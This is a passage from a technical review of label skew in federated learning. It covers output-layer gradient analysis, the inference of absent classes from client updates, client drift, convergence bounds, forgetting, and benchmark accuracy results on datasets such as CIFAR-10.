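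The two entries differ in size, 0.25 against 0.125, but using the size requires knowing $\bar p_j$. Perifanis and Pavlidis had this problem with a trained model and a client that held five sketches: a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The gradient for "line" was +0.0049, although the client had a line, and the gradient for "sun" was +0.0038, although it had no sun. The model gave the triangle a high probability of being a line, which raised the average probability of "line" just above one fifth, its share of the client's labels. The five lowest entries therefore included "sun" instead of "line".

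Weight rows can show whether a class is scarce or absent when the biases cannot. Suppose the dominant-class client's B samples have the features (1, 0) and all its other samples have (0, 1). The gradient of row B is then (−0.094, 0.219). Its entries add up to the bias gradient of 0.125, but the first is negative, so the first weight rises even though the bias falls. If the client had no B samples, the gradient would be (0, 0.25), and no weight in the row would rise.

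*Decaf* uses this to test for absent classes in networks whose features are never negative. If none of a class's weights rise, the test reports the class as absent. The test can fail when samples of different classes have similar features. If all the samples above had the same features, row B's gradient would be 0.125 times those features, so no weight would rise and the test would wrongly report B as absent. In *Decaf*'s experiments on five image datasets, the test found every absent class and never reported a present class as absent, even one that made up only 1% of a client's CIFAR-10 images.

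### Why an absent class always loses

If a client has no samples of class $j$, then $s_j = 0$ and the gradient for that class's bias is $\bar p_j$. Softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so the bias falls at every step, whatever data the client has.

*MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect on the weights as a pull and a push. Samples of class $j$ pull its row towards their features with strength $1 - p_{ij}$. Samples of other classes push the row away from their features with strength $p_{ij}$, so the row of a class missing from the client is only pushed.

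The push also lowers the score of inputs that the client has never seen. For an input with features $h'$, one step changes the score of an absent class by

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}\left(h_i\cdot h'+1\right)$$

If the features are never negative, no term in the sum can be negative, so the score for class $j$ falls for every input, including those that belong to the class. A client without tumour scans therefore makes its model less likely to recognise a tumour, although nothing in its data contradicts what the model had learned about tumours.

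A scarce class also loses score at first, but its bias stops moving once $\bar p_j = s_j$, when the model's average probability for the class equals the class's share of the client's data. In the dominant-class client, the biases of B, C and D stop moving when each class has an average probability of 1/8. An absent class would need a probability of exactly zero, which softmax can only approach as the score falls without limit, so each step keeps lowering the score by a smaller amount.

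Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, measured this kind of forgetting on CIFAR-10. They compared the global model's accuracy on each class with that of a client's model after local training with FedAvg. The client lacked six of the ten classes, and its model's accuracy on those six dropped sharply, in one case to almost zero.

In *MAP*, Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the weight rows. The gradients of the two missing classes' rows were large at first and nearly zero by the end of training, so most of the damage came early. After one pass over the data, the two rows were almost identical, leaving the model little to tell the missing classes apart. The formula partly explains this. The missing class with the higher score gets more probability, so the client's samples push its score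 down harder until the two scores are about the same.

Clients that hold a class can offset the updates from clients that lack it. If four single-class clients, one for each of A to D, each take one step from the untrained model, every bias receives one change of +0.75η and three of −0.25η. These changes average to zero, as they would if the four clients pooled their data. This balance requires all four clients to take part, and it is exact only for a single step.

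Jang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MPT*, studied what happens when a client leaves for good. In their simulation on photographs of road traffic, a vehicle holding 99.6% of the truck images dropped out after 15 rounds. The model then recognized trucks less accurately than in a run where the vehicle stayed, although overall accuracy kept rising. For this comparison, they replaced the output layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. The drop in truck accuracy therefore also came from changes in the earlier layers, which the output-layer formulas do not cover.

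### Several local steps and trained models

The formula describes one step, but FedAvg clients usually take many, and each step changes the probabilities used in the next. The table shows four steps for the single-class client with a learning rate of 1. To keep the numbers simple, the model has only biases and no features.

| Step | Probability of A before the step | Change in A's bias | Change in each other bias |
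|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | +0.750 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 0.475 | +0.525 | −0.175 |
| 3 | 0.646 | +0.354 | −0.118 |
| 4 | 0.745 | +0.255 | −0.085 |
| Total | | +1.884 | −0.628 |

The signs stay the same, but the sizes shrink as the model learns to answer "A" every time. If a server treated the total as four copies of the first step and divided it by four, it would estimate a share of 72% for A and 9% for each of the others, making the client look much less skewed than it is. To get the correct shares, the server has to estimate how the probabilities changed between steps, and it has only the first and last models.

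Small batches add noise because each step depends on the class shares in one batch, which can lack a class that the client has. In a batch of ten samples from a client with ten equal classes, a given class is missing about 35% of the time. A step without the class lowers its score, but later batches that contain the class raise it again.

The model's accuracy matters as well. Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, derive a formula for the expected change in a bias. Let $\mathcal{E}_j$ be the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on samples of other classes, and let the client make $R$ passes over its data, each counted as one step. Then

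$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_j] = \eta R\left(s_j\sum_c \mathcal{E}_c-\mathcal{E}_j\right)$$

In an untrained model with $C$ classes, every $\mathcal{E}_c$ is $1/C$ and the formula becomes $\eta R\,(s_j - 1/C)$, which matches the four-class table for $R = 1$. As the model improves, the errors shrink and so does the update. If every $\mathcal{E}_c$ is 0.02, one step by the missing-class client changes the biases by (0.02, 0, 0, −0.02) times η, which is the same pattern as in the untrained model but 12.5 times smaller. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* notes that such small updates make label estimates very sensitive to noise.

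Errors are also rarely the same for all classes. Suppose the model often mistakes other classes for B, with $\mathcal{E}_B = 0.05$ and 0.01 for the other three. A client with equal shares of all four classes then changes its biases by η(0.01, −0.03, 0.01, 0.01). This looks like the update of a client with few examples of B, although the client has as many of B as of any other class.

An untrained output layer may not predict equal probabilities. Perifanis and Pavlidis put a randomly initialised output layer on a network pretrained on a large image collection. Its loss on ten classes was about 8.6, compared with 2.3 for equal probabilities, and its accuracy was 6%. The layer gave high probabilities to wrong classes, so subtracting the bias gradients from 1/10 would not have given the right class shares.

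### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Momentum adds a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous movement to each new step, so early gradients keep acting. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* shows that, over $m$ local steps, the gradient from step $\tau$ ends up in the update with the weight

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\,m+1-\tau}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 6.5 and the last has a weight of 1. FedProx, a training method that penalises a client for moving away from the global model, gives early gradients less weight than late ones. All these weights are positive with normal settings, so an absent class's bias still falls, but a server that ignores them will get the scale of the update wrong.

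Adam, a widely used optimizer, does more to hide the shares. It divides each parameter's movement by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so on the first step every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the four-class example, the single-class client and the dominant-class client would both change their biases by (+η, −η, −η, −η), although one holds only A and the other holds all four classes. Chen and Vikalo note that Adam's updates are not proportional to the gradients, but they could still tell balanced clients from unbalanced ones in their experiments.

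Adaptive optimizers such as Adam preserve the direction of a bias update better than its size. The gradient of an absent class's bias is always positive, so if a client starts each round with a fresh optimizer state, Adam's running average of that gradient is positive too and the bias keeps falling. The experiments in *Decaf* used Adadelta, which also rescales each parameter separately, and the test for absent classes still worked.

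Weight decay can raise an absent class's output weights even when the gradient lowers them, because it pulls each parameter towards zero at every step and so raises negative weights. Suppose the weight is −0.2, the decay rate is 0.001 and the learning rate is η. Decay raises the weight by 0.0002η per step. If the model is accurate and gives the class an average probability of 0.0001, and the matching feature is 0.5, the gradient lowers the weight by only 0.00005η. The weight rises overall, so a test that looks for rising weights would count the class as present. Decay also moves the rows that a repair method tries to keep fixed, as Li and colleagues note in *MAP*.

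### Features that can be negative

The argument that an absent class's weights never rise holds only if the features entering the output layer are never negative. Many networks meet this condition by applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, before the output layer. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1, so a feature can be negative, and a training step then raises the matching weight instead of lowering it.

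Methods that read labels from the signs of the weights break when the network uses Tanh instead of ReLU. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, one such method recovered 98% of the labels in a batch from a small untrained network with ReLU, but only 6% from the same network with Tanh.

The bias formula does not contain the features, so the bias of an absent class falls regardless of the activation function. However, some networks have no bias in the last layer, and *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation* (2023) notes that bias-based methods cannot be used on them.

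Negative features also allow the absent class's score to rise for some inputs. This can happen when an input's features point in nearly the opposite direction to those of the client's samples, because $h_i\cdot h'+1$ can then be negative. In *MAP*, Li and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with some of the ten digits left out. The missing digits' weight rows became inaccurate and tended to be shorter than the others, whether or not the network had ReLU before the output layer.

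## How local training pulls clients apart

As noted earlier, FedAvg is ordinary gradient descent if every client takes one step on all its data and the server averages every result. With $F_k$ for client $k$'s loss and $f$ for the loss on everyone's data, the average is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\theta-\eta\nabla F_k(\theta)\right)=\theta-\eta\nabla f(\theta)$$

Label skew therefore does no harm in this case, even if each client has a single class. FedAvg usually differs from this case because clients take many steps before they send their updates to the server, which causes client drift, and because the server picks only some of the clients in each round.

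### Drift in a model with one parameter

In a simple example, the model ignores its input and gives class A the probability $P(A)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its only parameter. Client 1 has 75% of the data, all from class A, and client 2 has the other 25%, all from class B. The loss on the pooled data is lowest when $P(A)$ is 0.75, which means $z=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. With a learning rate of 1, each local step raises client 1's $z$ by $1-P(A)$ and lowers client 2's by $P(A)$. The table shows one round that starts at the optimum.

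| Local steps | Client 1's change | Client 2's change | Change in the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.250 | −0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.456 | −1.336 | +0.008 |
| 10 | +1.404 | −3.196 | +0.254 |

After one step the clients' changes cancel in the average, because client 1 has three times the data and moves a third as far. Each client's later steps get smaller as its model learns to predict its only class. Client 2's steps start larger and shrink by a larger proportion. Over ten steps, client 2 moves 43% as far as it would have if its steps had stayed the same size, compared with 56% for client 1, so the average moves towards A.

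That one round changes $P(A)$ from 75% to 79%. If the rounds continue, the model settles near $z=1.45$, where $P(A)$ is 81%, instead of returning to 75%. A smaller learning rate reduces the error. Ten steps at a rate of 0.1 move the average by only 0.002, but they make less progress when the model starts far from the optimum.

The change after two steps is tiny because the curvature of this loss, $P(A)(1-P(A))$, doesn't depend on the label. Both clients' gradients therefore change at the same rate when they begin to move apart, and the effects nearly cancel in the average. The drift appears only because the curvature changes as the clients move. In a model with input features, clients with different classes usually have different features and therefore different curvature from the start, so the cancellation fails sooner.

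*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes how each client moves towards the optimum of its own loss, so the server moves towards the average of the clients' optima, which can be far from the optimum of the average loss. A single-class client such as client 1 has no finite optimum unless training includes weight decay, because its loss keeps falling as $z$ grows without limit.

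Client models drift more in some layers than in others. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) compared client models after local training on CIFAR-10 and found them least alike in the deeper layers, especially the classifier. This fits the output-layer gradients described above, which depend directly on the client's labels. Zhao and colleagues compared FedAvg's weights with those from ordinary training after one round. The difference grew with label skew in every layer, most strongly in the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected one.

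### Rounds that lose a class

Suppose there are 100 single-class clients, ten for each of ten classes, and the server draws ten per round. A given class is absent from the round if all ten come from the 90 clients without it:

$$\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.33$$

When each client holds a single class, an average of 3.3 of the ten classes are missing from a round, and all ten are present in only about one round in 1,700. If each client holds two classes, the chance that a given class is absent falls from 33% to about 10%. If each client lacks just one class, that chance is practically zero. With an equal split, every round includes all ten classes.

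When a class is absent from a round, one full-batch step from an untrained model lowers the class's bias by $0.1\eta$, and no client offsets the change. In a dominant-class split, where 80% of each client's data belong to one class, no class is ever absent. But a third of rounds include none of a given class's main clients, and in those rounds the class makes up about 2% of the data instead of 10%.

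How the server samples clients can also shift the result. In the one-parameter example, suppose the server draws one of the two clients with equal chance each round and adopts that client's model after one step. The model then moves around $P(A)=50\%$, because the sampling does not account for client 1 having three times the data. If the server draws client 1 three times as often as client 2, the expected change at the optimum is zero, although single rounds still move $z$ by +0.25 or −0.75. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) gives an error bound for FedAvg with a separate term for biased sampling. That term does not contain the learning rate, so smaller steps cannot remove it.

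Experiments have given conflicting results on how much client sampling matters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, trained logistic regression on four datasets, including MNIST with two digits per client, and found that using fewer clients per round had little effect. They reduced the learning rate after every round, which dampens the changes in the model caused by sampling different clients each time. In NIID-Bench, Li and colleagues found that sampling only some clients made training unstable, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* reports that using more clients per round reduces the harm from label skew.

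### What the convergence bounds measure

Zhao and colleagues bounded the distance between the FedAvg model $\theta^F$ and a model $\theta^C$ trained on the pooled data for the same number of steps. If clients take $m$ local steps per round, then after round $r$

$$\|\theta^F_r-\theta^C_r\|\le\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}a_k^m\,\|\theta^F_{r-1}-\theta^C_{r-1}\|+\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}D_k\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}a_k^j\,g_j$$

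Here $D_k$ is the Manhattan distance between client $k$'s label mix and the overall mix, and $g_j$ is the largest gradient of any class at an earlier step of the pooled training. The factor $a_k$ is 1 plus $\eta$ times a limit on how fast the class gradients can change. The first term carries over the gap from the previous round, and the second adds new divergence from label skew. With one local step, the sum over $j$ is empty, so the second term is zero. The bound assumes that samples of a class come from the same distribution at every client, and it ignores the error from finite samples.

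Li, Yang and colleagues instead bound the loss. They measure heterogeneity by

$$\Gamma=f^*-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}F_k^*$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest loss one shared model can reach on everyone's data and $F_k^*$ is the lowest loss client $k$ could reach alone. If all clients take part and the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the step count, the remaining error after $T$ local steps falls in proportion to $Q/T$ or faster, apart from a term for the starting point, with

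$$Q=\sum_k\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\right)^2\sigma_k^2+6L\Gamma+8(m-1)^2M^2$$

The $\sigma_k^2$ measure the noise from small batches, $L$ limits the curvature of the losses, and $M$ limits the size of the gradients. If only $K$ clients take part, drawn in proportion to their data, there is an extra term of $4m^2M^2/K$. The proof requires every client's loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least a minimum curvature. Neural network losses do not meet this condition, and neither does a single-class client's loss unless training includes weight decay.

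Karimireddy and colleagues assume bounded gradient dissimilarity. For $N$ clients of equal weight, there are constants $G$ and $B$ such that at every $\theta$

$$\frac1N\sum_k\|\nabla F_k(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2$$

For identical clients, $G=0$ and $B=1$. At the shared optimum, the gradient of $f$ is zero, so $G^2$ must be at least the average squared gradient that clients still have there. If the server draws $S$ of the $N$ clients and the losses are strongly convex, the number of rounds needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

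$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu mS\varepsilon}+\left(1-\frac SN\right)\frac{G^2}{\mu S\varepsilon}+\frac{\sqrt L\,G}{\mu\sqrt\varepsilon}+\frac{B^2L}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature. The terms account for batch noise, client sampling, drift and ordinary optimization, in that order. The sampling term is zero when every client takes part. The drift term remains however many local steps the clients take. The same paper proves that some such term is unavoidable, with examples in which FedAvg has an error of at least the order of $G^2/(\mu R^2)$ after $R$ rounds, even with full batches and every client present.

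The next table gives each bound's measure of skew for ten equally common classes. The values of $\Gamma$ and $G^2$ are for a model with only biases, where both can be calculated exactly. The random split draws each client's shares from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 0.5, and its values are averages over many clients.

| Split | Manhattan distance $D_k$ | $\Gamma$ | $G^2$ |
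|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One missing class | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Single class | 1.80 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

All three measures rank the splits in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between splits differ. Going from missing-class to single-class clients multiplies the Manhattan distance by 9, $\Gamma$ by 22 and $G^2$ by 81. In the SCAFFOLD analysis, the bound's drift term depends on $G$ and its sampling term on $G^2$, which implies that single-class splits harm training most when the server samples few clients.

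In this simple model, $G^2$ is the average squared difference between a client's class shares and the overall shares. *Fast Convergence through Distributed Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Federated Learning* (Nair, Jagadeesh and Datta, 2026) uses the same quantity for networks in general. Its bound allows non-convex losses but requires all clients to take part. The bound has one term for differences in class shares and another for differences between clients' samples of the same class. Both terms carry the factor $(m-1)^2$, so they vanish with one local step. A client can remove the first term completely by adding samples of its scarce classes, but the effect on the second depends on how realistic those samples are.

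### Where the bounds exceed the observed harm

Several of these worst-case bounds are far above the actual values in particular cases. With one full-batch step and every client present, the split has no effect, but the constant $Q$ from Li, Yang and colleagues still contains $6L\Gamma$. The bound by Zhao and colleagues multiplies the previous gap by $a_k^m$ each round. If $a_k$ is 1.1 and clients take ten steps per round, the factor is 2.6 for one round and about 14,000 over ten, so the bound soon becomes uninformative.

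Zhao and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among ten single-class clients with 5,000 images each. With batches of 100, one pass over the data takes 50 local steps and five passes take 250. This increase would multiply a term in $(m-1)^2$ by about 26, yet their training curves for one pass and five passes mostly overlapped. The comparison is loose because their network is not convex, but most of the damage evidently occurred within a single pass. In these experiments "$E=1$" means one pass, while in the proofs it means one step.

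*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the gap to cancellation. Gradient dissimilarity adds up how far each client is pulled, even if the pulls are in opposite directions. The paper instead proposes measuring the average drift at the optimum, which is the average change in the clients' models after they train locally from the shared optimum, divided by the number of steps and the learning rate. In the one-parameter example, ten steps give an average drift of 0.025, while the root-mean-square gradient of the clients is 0.43, about 17 times larger. On several realistic federated tasks, the paper found an average drift close to zero.

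Wang and colleagues' result supports FedAvg on natural data more than on the splits studied here. Their main theoretical example assumes that the same input has the same label probabilities at every client. Label skew breaks this assumption, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. They accept that convergence gets worse as heterogeneity grows on artificial, highly skewed datasets.

Local steps can speed up training even when clients differ. Standard proofs require a learning rate of about $1/m$ or less, which cancels any gain from extra steps. Crawshaw, Woodworth and Liu (2025), in *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression*, studied two-class problems with separable data, where some linear model classifies every client's data correctly. After a warm-up with a small learning rate, the loss falls in proportion to $1/(mR)$ over $R$ rounds of $m$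 local steps, so doubling the local steps halves the rounds still needed. Their follow-up, *Constant Stepsize Local GD for Logistic Regression* (2025), proved a similar rate for any constant learning rate after an initial unstable phase. Both results depend on separability, which allows one model to bring every client's loss towards zero. This is impossible in the one-parameter example, where any gain for one client is a loss for the other.

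Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated the exact worst case for quadratic losses when all clients take part with full batches. Let the curvature lie between $\mu$ and $L$, and let $\zeta$ be the root-mean-square client gradient at the optimum. The final error is then at most

$$\zeta\,\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}},\qquad \chi=\frac{1-(1-\eta L)^m}{1-(1-\eta\mu)^m}$$

for learning rates up to $1/L$. A smaller $\chi$ means faster convergence. The table uses $\mu=1$, $L=20$ and $\eta=1/20$. Its last column assumes that the server rescales the averaged update to suit $\chi$.

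| Local steps | $\chi$ | Worst final error, for $\zeta=1$ | Distance to the final point left after each round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 10.3 | 0.08 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 | 0% |

More local steps make each round more effective but shift the point that training converges to. The worst case requires clients' losses to differ in curvature. If the losses are quadratic with equal curvature, local training causes no error at any number of steps, however much the clients' optima differ.

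An equal split removes this disagreement but not every error. In *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning*, Tang and Peng (2026) gave every client the same loss and added random noise to the gradients. With a constant learning rate, the model's long-run average still differs from the optimum if the curvature changes around it. One part of this error is proportional to $\eta/N$ and shrinks as clients join, but another is proportional to $\eta^2(m-1)/4$ and does not. Both parts come from the noise. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) notes that heterogeneity adds a separate bias if the clients' losses also differ. I.i.d. clients are therefore a baseline with a little drift.

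### Forgetting within and between rounds

The convergence bounds track one overall loss, which can fall while accuracy on some classes gets worse. *Flashback* (2024) divides this forgetting by when it occurs. In local forgetting, a client's model does worse on some classes than the global model it received. In aggregation forgetting, the averaged model does worse on some classes than the client models that went into it. Together they produce round forgetting, the drop from one global model to the next.

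*Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) shows local forgetting on CIFAR-10. After local training, each client's model did much better on that client's data than on other clients' data. This was still true at round 1,200, about a third of the way through training, so forgetting is not limited to the first rounds.

*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) followed the global model between rounds. The experiment divided the data among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and drew ten clients per round for 200 rounds. Accuracy on individual classes swung widely from one round to the next, whereas with i.i.d. clients the model predicted all classes about equally well in each round. The paper measures forgetting by how far each class ends below its best earlier accuracy. For $C$ classes and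 final round $R$,

$$\mathcal F=\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\max_{r<R}\left(A_j^r-A_j^R\right)$$

where $A_j^r$ is the accuracy on class $j$ after round $r$. A class that peaks at 80% and ends at 50% contributes 30 points. A class that the model never learns contributes nothing, so a low score does not prove that the model treats all classes well.

Tirana and colleagues saw this difference in split federated learning, where each client trains only the first layers of the network and sends their outputs and the labels to the server, which trains the remaining layers on one client after another. The clients' layers drift apart as in FedAvg. The server's layers instead adapt to each client in turn and forget the classes of clients processed earlier in the same round. The main classes of the last clients processed consistently had the highest accuracy.

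The researchers therefore also measured the performance gap, which is how far each class lies below the best class, averaged over classes. For a small network on CIFAR-10 with 80% of each class at its main clients, they compared a random processing order with a fixed cycle through the classes:

| Processing order | Forgetting $\mathcal F$, in points | Performance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 46 |
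| Fixed cycle, one client per class | 33.5 | 29 |
| Fixed cycle, ten clients per class in a row | 28 | 43 |

When the server processed ten clients of the same class in a row, the forgetting score was lowest, but the gap was almost as large as with the random order. At this level of skew, moving more layers from the server to the clients raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. In these runs, the server's processing order did more harm than drift among the clients.

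In all these experiments, the clients that hold a class eventually return. Jang and colleagues studied vehicles that leave for good, and also tested each class in turn as the one the departing vehicle mostly held. In every case, the model recognized that class less well than when the vehicle stayed, and the drop was larger when the other vehicles had fewer samples of the class.

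## Measured accuracy under each split

In most of the experiments below, accuracy is the share of test samples that the shared model classifies correctly, on a test set with the same class mix as the whole dataset. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 10%, so a result near 10% means training has failed.

### First results, 2016 to 2019

McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST among 100 clients and counted the rounds FedAvg needed to reach a target accuracy. Compared with taking one step per round, extra local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 35 to 46 when the images were shuffled, and by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7 when most clients held only two digits. They were surprised that averaging models trained on different pairs of digits helped at all, and took this as strong evidence that the method was robust.

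Zhao and colleagues tested a more extreme split, with a single class per client. Accuracy fell by up to 55%, but by much less when each client had two classes. The dataset accounts for part of the contrast with the earlier paper. Li and colleagues later found that MNIST is easy under most skewed splits and that CIFAR-10 is much harder, and they recommend including difficult tasks in benchmarks.

Hsu and colleagues tested Dirichlet splits in 2019. In their most skewed CIFAR-10 setting, FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy. Applying momentum at the server across rounds raised this to 76.9% on the same split, so accuracy on a skewed split also depends heavily on how the server combines the updates.

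### From equal shares to two classes per client

The most cited comparison of splits is NIID-Bench, by Li and colleagues. Its main experiments use ten clients that all take part in each of 50 rounds. On CIFAR-10, each client trains a small convolutional network for ten passes over its 5,000 images in batches of 64, or about 780 steps per round.

In their 2025 assessment, Jimenez and colleagues vary the skew in finer steps. They use 30 clients, 40 rounds and ten local passes, and adjust the Dirichlet parameter until the Hellinger distance between clients' label mixes reaches a chosen value. They repeat each label-skew experiment ten times with different random splits.

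The table puts the FedAvg results from both on one scale. The distances for NIID-Bench are approximate averages over pairs of clients, calculated from its splitting rules.

| Split of CIFAR-10 | Hellinger distance | Accuracy | Points below the equal split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 70.4% | – | Li and colleagues |
| Equal | 0 | 66.1% | – | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Dirichlet | 0.25 | 65.9% | 0.2 | Jimenez and colleagues |
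| Dirichlet | 0.50 | 63.4% | 2.7 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.5 | 0.57 | 68.2% | 2.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Dirichlet | 0.75 | 58.9% | 7.3 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Three classes per client | 0.82 | 58.3% | 12.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Two classes per client | 0.87 | 49.8% | 20.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Dirichlet | 0.90 | 43.2% | 22.9 | Jimenez and colleagues |
| One class per client | 1.00 | 10.0% | 60.4 | Li and colleagues |

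The two sets of experiments use different networks, optimizers and numbers of clients, yet accuracy falls with skew along nearly the same curve in both. Mild skew barely reduces accuracy, but the loss grows faster and faster as skew increases. The Manhattan distance between a client's label mix and the overall mix about doubles from the Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5 (0.92) to the single-class split (1.8), but the loss in accuracy becomes 27 times larger. Readers therefore learn little from a result for "non-IID data" unless it also gives the level of skew.

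Training also takes longer as the clients' label mixes become less equal. On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 5 rounds to get within 90% of its own best accuracy with equal clients, 9 at a distance of 0.75 and 15 at a distance of 0.9, although the target was much lower in the last case.

They describe the damage as a double threshold, with a clear decline above 0.5 and a steeper one above 0.75. Their results on other datasets only partly support this:

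| Dataset | Classes | Pooled data | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.75 | Distance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing photos) | 10 | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 70.5% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 58.9% | 43.2% |
| Physionet (heart recordings) | 27 | 63.7% | 58.0% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 7 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 59.1% |

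Covtype had already lost ten points of accuracy at a distance of 0.5. It is the only one of the four datasets with unequal class sizes, and the researchers conclude that skew reduces accuracy more on unbalanced datasets. One dataset is weak evidence for that, particularly since its accuracy at a distance of 0.9 had a standard deviation of almost nine points between runs. Testing at fixed distances of 0.5 and 0.75 also limits how precisely these experiments can locate a threshold.

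The pooled-data column shows that FedAvg can be less accurate than pooled training even with equal clients. It was 4.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and almost 6 points lower on Physionet. Comparing a skewed federation only with pooled training therefore includes this gap in the measured harm from skew.

NIID-Bench also compared FedAvg with three algorithms designed for skewed clients: FedProx; SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step with an estimate of the client's drift; and FedNova, which rescales updates by the number of local steps. None of the three was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, SCAFFOLD reached 69.8%, FedAvg 68.2%, FedProx 67.9% and FedNova 66.8%. These differences are small compared with the 20-point gap between an equal split and two classes per client. FedProx usually did best under label skew, but often with a penalty so small that it stayed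 close to FedAvg.

### Classes that a client lacks

In Dirichlet and fixed-class splits, clients hold their classes in unequal amounts and also lack some classes completely. *Disentangling Federated Learning Heterogeneity* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects with an indicator that has one component for uneven shares among the labels present and another for missing labels. The paper also derives a bound on the model's error on new data, which indicates that missing labels become the dominant risk as the number of clients grows and that accuracy on rare labels suffers most. With a fixed number of labels, adding clients was a main cause of uneven accuracy across classes. When more labels were missing overall, fewer clients were enough to cause a severe breakdown. Experiments on image datasets agreed with the indicator.

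One reason is that dividing a dataset among more clients leaves each with fewer samples, so a small class share is more likely to round down to zero. With ten classes and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 per class, a given class's share is less than one sample at 8% of clients that hold 900 samples and at 24% of clients that hold 90. With a parameter of 0.1, the figure rises from 50% to 63%. Going from ten clients to a hundred with the same parameter therefore also makes clients more likely to be missing classes.

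The shared model's accuracy can hide what happens to classes that a client lacks. In *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on graphs, where the samples are linked nodes, such as papers that cite each other or products that people buy together. They split each graph into one piece per client with an algorithm that keeps densely linked nodes together. After 100 rounds, they added nodes to each client's graph from classes the client had never had, and measured how often the client's own model classified these nodes correctly. The table shows FedAvg's results.

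| Graph | 3 clients | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 39.0% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 20.2% | 19.1% | 31.9% |
| PubMed (papers) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Amazon Computers (products) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

With federated training, accuracy on missing classes was practically zero on three of the five graphs. Clients that trained alone scored exactly zero on these classes on all five graphs, so federated training barely helped on those three. It avoided this collapse on Cora and CiteSeer. Accuracy on Cora fell as the number of clients grew, as the bound by Zeng and colleagues would suggest, but accuracy on CiteSeer did not.

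On PubMed with five clients, FedAvg correctly classified 81.9% of new nodes from classes the client already had, but 0.1% of those from classes it lacked. A client that checks the model only on its own past records would not notice this failure until a case from a missing class arrived.

*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, the clients' FedAvg models averaged 60.0% on test data with each client's own class mix and 10.1% on test data from all classes. Both figures are for client models after local training, not the shared model that the server sends out. Averaging the client models can restore some of the lost classes, as the earlier results on forgetting showed.

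There is least evidence for the mildest missing-class split, in which each client lacks one or two of many classes. NIID-Bench's fixed-class splits of ten-class datasets give each client one, two or three classes, so every client lacks at least seven. The curve in the first table suggests that the shared model would lose little accuracy under the mildest split, since a client missing one of ten classes has a Hellinger distance of only 0.23 from the balanced mix. The PubMed results are weak evidence for this case because that dataset has only three classes.

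### One class per client

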